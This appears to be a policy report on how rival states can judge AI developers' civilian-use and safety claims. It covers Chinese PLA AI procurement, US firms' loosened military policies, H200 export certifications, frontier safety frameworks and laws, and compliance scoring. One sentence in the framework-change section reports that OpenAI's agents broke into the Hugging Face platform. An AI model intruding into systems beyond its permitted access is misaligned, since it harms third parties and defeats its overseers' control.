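Americans often distrust Chinese civilian claims because of military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining civilian and military technology, industry and research. Its roots go back to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defence agenda. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) explains that Deng wanted the arms makers to help the civilian economy, while Xi also wants civilian firms and universities to help the armed forces.

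Xi has chaired a central commission on the policy since the Communist Party set it up in 2017. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven universities that work closely with China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The policy also has dedicated industrial parks, and one tenant of a park in Beijing sells combat simulations that it says several branches of the PLA use for training.

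The policy relies mostly on incentives. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes subsidies, tax incentives and other benefits for civilian companies that adapt their products to military use. But China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and a 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the government requisition civilian resources. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put defence orders first. So even if a firm in either country truthfully says it has no military customers, it can't promise that it will never have any.

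It is unclear how much military-civil fusion has achieved. McFaul and colleagues found many new suppliers winning military contracts, but they don't know whether the policy was responsible. China's technology companies grew enormously in the same years, and some would probably have looked for military customers anyway. State-owned arms makers still face little competition for major weapons. Beijing has recently used the phrase "military-civil fusion" less often in public, though its goals seem unchanged.

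### Who sells AI to the Chinese military

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found 3,789 organisations that had bid and 1,560 that had won at least once. They examined the 338 that had won two or more contracts and sorted them by what each said about its ownership.

| Type of supplier | Organisations with two or more contracts | Total recorded value | Average contract |
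|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Companies that declare no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The companies in the last row won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but only about a quarter of the recorded value. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and the state-owned arms maker China Electronics Technology Group won 90. So organisations with long-standing ties to the military still lead, while many smaller firms do modest pieces of work.

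Some of these firms are hard to describe as civilian. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016 by a former fighter aircraft designer, sold the PLA a combat drone that has flown missions around Japan and Taiwan. Others are closer to ordinary technology companies. iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation. Until 2021 it belonged to iFlytek, a well-known maker of speech-recognition software, which then reportedly sold its shares to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. After such a sale, iFlytek could accurately say that it doesn't own the military supplier, and a foreign reader could easily be more reassured by that than they should be.

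Among the universities, Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua University seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. Tsinghua also co-hosts the dialogue with Brookings that produced this year's proposals on human control. Its experts may still be sincere, but the contracts show that an institution's civilian status is a poor guide to whether its work is civilian. An Australian think tank's tracker rates Chinese universities by the risk that their research will help the military. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, the tracker rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and did not cover the other eight. East China Normal University, rated low, won five contracts, including one for software that helps uncrewed vehicles interpret their surroundings.

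The data exclude classified contracts and some notices from early 2023, and about a quarter of the notices list no price. The definition of AI is broad enough to include virtual reality and smart manufacturing. A company that declares no state ownership may still have hidden ties to the state. An award also doesn't prove that the product worked or that soldiers used it. The recorded total of $535.5 million is a tiny fraction of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year.

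The notices also don't show whether anyone lied, because an award contradicts a claim of exclusively civilian use only if the supplier made one. Many of the smaller companies advertise on their websites that their technology has both civilian and military uses.

### When the model's maker isn't the supplier

Some Chinese military projects use AI from companies that sold nothing to the PLA. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA's Academy of Military Science had built a military question-answering tool, ChatBIT, from an early version of Llama, a model that anyone can download from the American company Meta. Reuters based this on a paper the researchers had published that June. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said the PLA had no permission to use the model, but it could not recall copies that had already been downloaded.

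In October 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioned models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Its reporters had seen only some of the tenders, so these numbers are a poor guide to how widely the PLA uses either company's models. Both companies publish models that anyone can download, so a tender that names DeepSeek shows that some unit wanted its model, but not that DeepSeek supplied it or knew about it.

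A sincere claim of civilian use is therefore a poor predictor of who will use a downloadable model. A developer can make more reliable claims about its customers if it keeps the model on its own servers and knows who they are.

### American developers by the same test

The main American developers used to have stricter rules on military work than they do now.

| Company | Earlier position | Change |
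|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Usage policy banned "military and warfare" | Removed the phrase in January 2024 but kept a ban on developing weapons |
| Anthropic | General usage policy applied to government agencies too | From June 2024, let selected agencies use its models to analyse foreign intelligence |
| Meta | Llama's terms banned military use | In November 2024, made an exception for American national-security agencies and their contractors |
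| Google | AI principles of 2018 ruled out weapons | Dropped that commitment in February 2025 |

All four changes loosened the rules, and the companies made them within about 13 months. Meta's terms had barred all military use until, days after the ChatBIT report, it announced an exception for the US military. The companies had reasons unrelated to aggression, such as detecting cyberattacks or helping veterans. But a Chinese analyst who had relied on the old policies would have learned that a company can withdraw a promise about military use by editing a web page.

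In July 2025 the Pentagon gave awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. A Chinese researcher could identify all four developers as military suppliers from one announcement, while McFaul and colleagues had to sort through thousands of notices to study Chinese contracts. The ceilings total $800 million, well above the recorded value of all the Chinese contracts that McFaul and colleagues priced. This doesn't show that the Pentagon buys more AI, because a ceiling is not spending and the Chinese figures leave out secret work.

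The Georgetown dataset contains no American contracts, so it can't by itself show that China's military has drawn on private firms and universities more systematically than the US military has, as a news report on Magzter inferred from it. China has a named national policy and a long list of small suppliers, while the Pentagon has direct contracts with several of the companies that build the most capable models. It isn't obvious which of these should worry a rival more.

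Anthropic's refusal in 2026 to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance is the strongest evidence that an American developer's stated restrictions can be sincere. The refusal led the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Because it put government business at stake, it was a costly signal of what Anthropic wanted. A company that was only pretending to care about those limits would probably have given way.

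But a foreign government mostly wants to know what the American state will do, and the dispute was much less reassuring about that. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for insisting on a restriction, and it had three other developers under contract from the previous year, none of them bound by Anthropic's terms. Those terms were also narrow. A ban on lethal autonomous weapons still allows software that recommends targets to an officer, and a ban on domestic surveillance does not protect people in Beijing.

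Some evidence suggests that Chinese readers discounted the line between company and state long before these contracts. According to a 2025 study by Xiao, quoted by Patell and Guest, Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's work as American state power. They were reacting to AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. AlphaGo was plainly civilian software, and when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the laboratory's founders obtained a promise that its technology would not be used for military purposes. It is unclear whether the Chinese researchers knew of that promise, but if they did, it seems to have made little difference. Google's later change of policy makes their scepticism look reasonable.

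### The certificates for Nvidia's H200 chips

In 2026 the American government began to require a formal declaration of civilian use for some AI chips sold to China. Donald Trump had announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful but older chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out the terms in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau had previously refused such exports by default, but from 15 January it would consider each application on its merits if the exporter supplied the required certifications.

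Under the rule, the exporter, usually Nvidia or its competitor AMD, must certify that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence use or user, and that no such user will get remote access to them. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* wrongly reported that Chinese buyers must certify against military use. The buyer describes how it screens its own customers, and the exporter passes this on. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also list the intended remote users from China and seven other places, and verify that the buyer won't give models trained on the chips to any undisclosed party without the bureau's permission.

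An independent American laboratory must test the speed of sample chips from every shipment, but these tests don't show how the chips are used. For everything else, the bureau says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. The rule doesn't mention regular visits to Chinese data centres.

The only consequence stated in the rule is that an application without the certification goes back to a presumption of refusal. But under the law behind it, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The law firm ArentFox Schiff warned exporters about certification risk in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

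These penalties are misplaced because the certification exposes mainly the American exporter to them, while the Chinese buyer knows what the chips are doing and may gain from military work. The buyer risks losing future supplies, but that matters less if Beijing wants it to use Chinese chips anyway. The exporter earns money from the sale and is safer if it never learns of a breach. A rule that also punished exporters for failing to check for breaches would give them a better reason to do so.

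Officials also learn little from a certification by itself if every applicant must supply one. Suppose 20 of 100 Chinese buyers would let the military use their chips, and all 100 give the necessary assurances. If officials then checked the buyers, caught half of the risky ones and approved everyone else, the risky share would fall from 20% to 11% (10 of 90), entirely because of the checks.

The official records are mixed on that checking. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China and that the bureau had approved more than 879,000, so it evidently didn't approve everything. But Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that, according to the committee, every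 application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low". Because the rating was always the same, it couldn't help officials choose between buyers.

The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some of them only after they got their licences. A different American department issued those licences, on the condition that no military user would benefit. The two departments apply different legal definitions, so a firm can be on the Pentagon's list without counting as a "military end user" under export law. This leaves the public with little idea of what the certification rules out.

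Far fewer chips arrived than the bureau approved. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls called the shipments "trivial" in testimony to Congress in July. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to a Financial Times account in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing wanted companies to keep the hardware outside the mainland to protect Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

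Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chairman called suspected "smuggling fronts", and reporters found their offices empty. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to Congress that some of the company's chips had ended up in China but said Nvidia had not known. EconoTimes' *Nvidia General Counsel Says Chipmaker Refused Military-Project Requests* (2026) adds that Nvidia told Alibaba and ByteDance about the security conditions on their purchases. In October 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed, a Singapore firm at the centre of the smuggling inquiry, on an internal list of customers it would not sell to, but it did not tell the American authorities.

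This evidence concerns who received chips and by what route. It doesn't show whether any licensed H200 was used for military work, which would breach the certification itself. The same chip can switch from training a shopping assistant to sorting satellite images without being moved, so knowing who has it and how they got it isn't enough to tell how it is used.

Remote access also makes the buyer's location less important. Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Commerce Department issued a rule in November to close that loophole.

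### Evidence of military use, or easy conversion?

Rivals might discount a company's civilian-use claims because they have seen evidence of military use. The company could then earn trust by staying away from military customers. But rivals might instead discount any such claim, whatever the evidence, because civilian AI is so easy to convert to military use, in which case nothing the company did would help.

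If governments discount civilian-use claims because of evidence, they should treat firms with military contracts worse than firms without them. American policy towards Chinese institutions partly fits this pattern. The United States has put iFlytek and several military research institutes on its trade blacklist, but most of the private firms and universities that McFaul and colleagues identified face no American sanctions. The University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Berkeley ended one with Tsinghua, after a congressional report described the two Chinese universities' defence ties in 2024.

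Chip policy looks more like a response to easy conversion from civilian to military use. The Biden administration's 2022 controls required licences for certain advanced chips bound for China, whoever the buyer was (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). Under the 2026 rule, the bureau still presumes that it will refuse exports to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, including those with no known link to the PLA.

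The pattern makes sense if governments rely on evidence where they expect to find it. A university partnership has named people and a known subject, so an American partner can learn something about it from a record of defence work. A chip can be put to many uses once it is installed, so the buyer's past is a weaker guide to how it will be used. Hickey argues that the low cost of converting civilian AI to military use makes it hard for a state to signal purely civilian intentions. But he also says a developer's deployment policies and choice of partners affect how others see its intent, which would hardly be true if rivals ignored every claim.

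Neither explanation fully fits the Chinese reaction to AlphaGo. The researchers had no military contract to cite, and a Go program isn't obviously convertible to military use. They may have treated a leading company's success as a measure of national strength. Since the 2025 awards, Chinese analysts haven't needed that assumption for the four American developers, because the contracts are evidence enough.

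Suspicion probably starts high because civilian AI is easy to convert to military use, and it differs between firms because their procurement records differ. Separating these effects properly would require comparing an intelligence agency's ratings of two similar developers, one with military customers and one without, but agencies don't publish such ratings. Political incentives also favour treating all developers alike. In CSET's *China is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, Bresnick sees momentum in Washington towards "the sledgehammer approach because it's easy".

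### Claims about named systems and customers

Even a rival who thinks civilian AI is easy to convert to military use can check some narrower claims. When the Pentagon put Tencent on its list of military companies in January 2025, the company called this a mistake and said it was not a military supplier. A single PLA notice awarding Tencent a contract would contradict that. No similar record could contradict a claim as broad as "Our AI benefits humanity", so an analyst cannot check it.

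Claims about hardware are easier to check because observers can sometimes recognise it. If Sichuan Tengden had said that it made only cargo drones, a photograph of its combat drone near Taiwan would have shown the claim to be false. Purchases by public bodies also leave records. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reported a university procurement result from 21 October that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. That record alone doesn't show whether the cards were exported under a licence. With serial numbers, American officials could have traced the cards to an exporter and checked whether the university was the customer named in the licence application.

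Companies can make their civilian-use claims harder to evade. iFlytek's sale of its military-supplying subsidiary shows that a promise should cover affiliates and firms controlled by the company's executives, and it should cover resellers too. A company might usefully state that no armed force buys a certain model from it, its affiliates or its resellers, and that it will announce any change within 30 days. A rival could check that statement against tenders, contractors' accounts and what former employees remember.

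A serious weakness of the method is that the traces may disappear as a firm's relationship with the PLA grows. McFaul and colleagues note that a Chinese firm that wins a public contract can gain access to invitation-only work that the PLA doesn't advertise. Award notices may therefore work best for detecting newcomers doing small jobs. Beijing could also stop publishing notices if Washington keeps using them to choose whom to sanction, and the Pentagon has classified contracts of its own.

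## What published safety frameworks say and what gives them force

A foreign analyst who knows who buys a company's models will next want to know how the company tests them and what would make it hold one back. Developers set this out in safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers that had published one. Several governments have since written parts of these frameworks into law, which gives them backing that doctrine briefings and diplomatic papers lack.

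### What the frameworks have in common

In most frameworks, the developer names a few ways its models could cause a catastrophe, describes the capability that would make each one possible, tests for that capability and promises safeguards if a model has it. OpenAI tracks only capabilities whose harms would be plausible, measurable, severe, new and irreversible, according to The Decoder.

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the Chinese *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published the Chinese framework in July 2025.

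| Framework | Dangers covered | What happens past a threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Stronger safeguards; a required delay only in some circumstances | The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", during development too | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
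| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Tighter security and a risk review before release | Google's own governance bodies |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical threats; manipulation; loss of control | Yellow zone, controlled release; red zone, suspension | Each developer that adopts it |

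The Chinese framework has the plainest rule, which is to stop if a model is in the red zone. But the laboratory wrote it as a guide for developers in general, so it doesn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Most of the thresholds are described in words rather than set as scores. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is at the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI judges how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they must be. Safeguards can be described even more vaguely. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the company never stated how confident it must be that its safeguards work. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls that framework's new governance section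 thin and finds that it still relies on the company's internal judgement.

### From a test result to a decision

Anthropic's threshold for automated research probably matters most to a rival. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI able to do the work of large research teams could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", and lists weapons development among the fields affected. For now, the company tests only for automation of AI research.

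A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. In the policy's example of doubling, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Fitting two such years into one would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

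Suppose Anthropic's staff estimate that the past year brought a 60-fold gain. If the normal pace is ninefold a year, doubling it means making two years' gains in one, or 81-fold, so the year falls short of the threshold. But if they put the normal pace at 7.5-fold, doubling it requires only a 56-fold gain, and the same year crosses the threshold. Nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without AI, so a small disagreement about the baseline can determine whether the threshold is crossed. Since July 2026, the policy has also treated the threshold as not crossed if AI speeds up research only enough to offset a slowdown elsewhere.

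If Anthropic concludes that the model has crossed the line, what it must do next depends largely on its competitors:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can contain the risk, it must match their safeguards and delay until it does.
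- In any other case the policy does not force a delay. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the benefits justify the risks.

In the last case, Anthropic might argue that its model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the risk report. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it would make that decision itself.

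Anthropic's policy involves outsiders late in the process. It requires an external review if a model has crossed the research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public report that readers can't judge the risk. The trust can also request a review at any time, but that review may stay private. For a public review, the company asks for comments within 30 days, but reviewers can't block a release. If a model is for internal use only, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, and it could already be using the model by then.

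In September 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's framework called for stronger safeguards at that level but did not rule out a release. A foreign reader should therefore not assume that a developer will stop when a model crosses a threshold.

### From voluntary promise to law

The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and some still are. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the British research centre GovAI, notes that the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

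| Instrument | Date | Main duties | What backs it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI Safety Commitments | December 2024 | Safety teams; testing before release; more transparency | Reputation with customers and officials |
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | A safety framework; reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days; outside evaluation in many cases | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
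| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published framework; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Fines of up to $1 million per violation; protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations |
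| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Duties similar to California's | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed the first set of Chinese AI safety commitments through an industry alliance. A think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs the alliance's secretariat, so officials might contact a company that ignored its promise, even though no law requires it to comply. Foreign governments would be unlikely to learn of that contact.

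Signing the EU code is also voluntary, but the AI Act underlying it is binding. Meta refused to sign, so it must show its compliance another way. Legal requirements for audits are still new. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

SB 53 is much less strict than its predecessor, SB 1047. The governor vetoed that bill and convened a group of experts to propose another approach, according to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 mostly requires a company to publish a framework, follow it and tell the truth about it. It doesn't set a minimum level of safety for frameworks, and a developer can lower its own standards if it publishes the change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Americans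 for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) also points out that the law gives officials no emergency powers to respond to an imminent catastrophe.

A foreign reader also has to check which document the law covers. Anthropic describes its best-known policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary, and it wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California. OpenAI (2026) made the same division in May, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European rules and kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider internal practice. A regulator may therefore be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the better-known document. However, SB 53 also forbids a developer from making materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them.

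A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would risk a fine of $1 million (0.005% of revenue) for one violation in California, and up to $600 million (3%) in Europe. The Californian fine is trivial for such a company, and the publicity from a lawsuit by the state's attorney general would probably hurt it more.

### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen to rely on promises from AI companies rather than on law. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor who assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives all their reports.

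The accord had no dates until December. The companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have now agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They aim to set minimum internal standards and hold the first meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027. But there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

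Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". A foreign government could confirm from a press release that a company had hired an auditor. But the accord sends the auditor's report to the company's own board, so the government would need somebody to publish it to learn what the auditor found.

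### Reading the frameworks from abroad

The frameworks mainly address models that malfunction, outsiders who steal or abuse them, and employees who go rogue. Anthropic goes unusually far on rogue insiders, recommending controls that would restrain even a company's chief executive. But Beijing has more reason to fear a lawful order from Washington, and the frameworks contain almost nothing that would restrain one.

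California's law explicitly excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. American readers can't learn what rules bind the Chinese army from China's main regulation on generative AI either, because the regulation, in force since August 2023, covers services offered to the public but not what the army runs on its own servers.

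It is also unclear whether the frameworks cover military versions of a model. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Anthropic's policy requires risk reports to cover its publicly deployed models and the riskiest of those it uses internally, but doesn't mention versions supplied only to a government. The policy also allows the company to withhold material for national security reasons. As with model specifications, a reassuring report on the public model is weak evidence about the military version.

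Some American safety measures could look like military preparation to a rival. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can give national security agencies early access to models with strong cyber capabilities. The scheme is voluntary and gives the government no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials may well want to find dangers before criminals do, but early access would also let an intelligence agency learn what a new model can attack before the targets know the model exists. The White House had not published the details by September, when advocacy groups asked for them in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

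The choice of officials adds to the difficulty. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force that oversees the accord, and the task force has told companies to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Domestic readers may take this as a sign that the government is serious about safety, but Chinese readers will notice that the head of US intelligence is the first to hear when a model does something alarming.

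The security promises are partly meant to keep the rival state out. Anthropic plans ambitious research on protecting its models from "the world’s best-resourced attackers", who certainly include Chinese intelligence. Preventing theft is sensible because a stolen model could do great harm, but a government doesn't worry less about a rival's technology when it learns that the technology will be harder to inspect.

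Following a framework faithfully could alarm a rival too. If Anthropic announced, as it promised to, that its models had crossed the threshold for automated research, it would be admitting a serious risk. Beijing would also learn that an American company might be about to pull far ahead, and Patell and Guest expect assurances to be hardest to believe in that situation. Silence might not be better, because rumours might suggest an even larger lead.

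### Promises that change every few months

A rival also has to allow for changes to these frameworks. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in the first seven months of 2026, and Google DeepMind has published four in less than two years. Many of the changes improve or clarify the frameworks, which would soon be useless if they never changed, but others remove commitments. Until April 2025, for example, OpenAI promised not to release any model above "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). It began rewriting its framework again in August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026).

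Anthropic made its largest change in February 2026. Its original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version replaced this commitment with the conditional promises described above. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

That argument is reasonable, but a company that simply wanted to keep up would say the same thing, and it is hard to tell from abroad which motive is the real one. One advantage of the new promises over the old one is that they give competitors, including Chinese ones, a way to influence Anthropic. If every competitor with a highly capable model could show that it had contained the risk, Anthropic would have to do at least as well. This resembles the stag hunt, in which each side will hold back if it is confident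 that the other will too. But Anthropic decides whether the evidence is strong enough, and a Chinese laboratory would have to reveal a lot to provide it.

Anthropic's board must approve each change to the company's safety framework in consultation with the trust, but the company can publish the new text and a list of changes as late as the day they take effect, so a foreign government could get no warning. Thirty days' notice before a change took effect would be more useful to that government than California's rule, which requires publication within 30 days afterwards.

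### Why a legal process may be harder to fake

All this makes the frameworks poor signals of a state's intentions, but they are harder to fake than diplomatic assurances. Only a few people need to know that a minister's promise of restraint is false, while a developer faking its safety process would have to involve many more and keep them quiet for years.

Anthropic promises to show its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, let staff report violations anonymously, and commission a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. If a report contained a serious lie and each of 200 employees independently had a 1% chance of exposing it within a year, the chance that at least one would do so is 87%. But employees would share loyalties and fears, so the real chance could be much lower. Whistleblower protection in California makes it somewhat higher than it would be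 for a secret government programme, where people can be imprisoned for speaking out.

The enforcers are also partly independent of the White House. California's attorney general answers to the state's voters, and the European Commission can demand documents from American companies and fine them. Chinese developers that sell their most powerful models in Europe fall under the same European rules, so the EU code is the closest thing to a shared safety standard for American and Chinese companies. Beijing would have less reason to suspect a cover-up than if Washington were checking its own suppliers, though it might not consider Brussels neutral.

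Foreign governments would benefit from incident reporting mostly indirectly. Companies send their reports to regulators, and California keeps individual reports confidential. From 2027, the state's emergency services office will publish a yearly summary without names. The summary might show whether accidents are becoming more common, but it couldn't help an official in Beijing decide whether a particular intrusion was an accident.

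Spending on safety measures is weak evidence of a government's intentions. OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin. This suggests that the company is serious about accidents, but a developer with hostile plans would also accept a similar overhead to keep its models under control.

The legal rules would be more useful to a rival if they also applied to models in government service. A developer could state in its framework whether the version it supplies to an armed force passes the same tests, and who may waive them. Anthropic already discloses when it has removed something from a risk report, even if it can't disclose what. It could treat military exemptions the same way, by publishing how many it has granted and which safeguards they affect. The armed forces would dislike this, and an enemy might learn something from the list, but without such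 disclosure, a foreign reader is left to assume that the developer can drop every safeguard when the customer is the state.

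## Observed conduct: did developers do what they declared?

AI companies have made detailed public promises about safety since 2023, so a rival state can now compare some of those promises with what the companies did. Researchers have scored part of this record, and the rest comes from incidents that companies or governments made public.

When a developer's conduct doesn't match its declaration, a rival has to work out why. The developer may have broken its promise while the promise still stood, which is evidence of bad faith or at least carelessness. It may have openly withdrawn the promise, which shows roughly how much it was willing to give up to keep it. Or it may have meant what it said but lacked the control to carry it out. In that case, a rival learns little about the developer's intentions but has good reason to expect accidents.

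### Scores for keeping promises

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

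The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The forum publishes guidance on meeting commitments of this kind, so its members may simply be better at documenting what they do.

A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had met the indicator, so one that guarded its models well but didn't disclose it scored nothing. The lowest average was for protecting model weights, at 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores it reports.) Keeping these protections secret is sensible, so the scores can't show which companies were careless. The highest average, 92%, was for watermarking AI-made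 sound and images, partly because companies that produce neither met the commitment automatically. The researchers also gave credit for a good step even when other conduct undercut it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with a child-safety group, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, twenty companies promised to set limits on the risk they would tolerate and to publish safety frameworks. By late 2025, eight had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). This is the clearest broken promise in the record, because anyone can check whether a framework exists. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their limits. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether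 they had kept that promise.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found many commitments too vague for anyone to determine whether the company had kept them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for hiring outsiders to check compliance, which only Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had by then committed to do. Outside reviews of a developer's practice, such as METR's review of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, remain rare.

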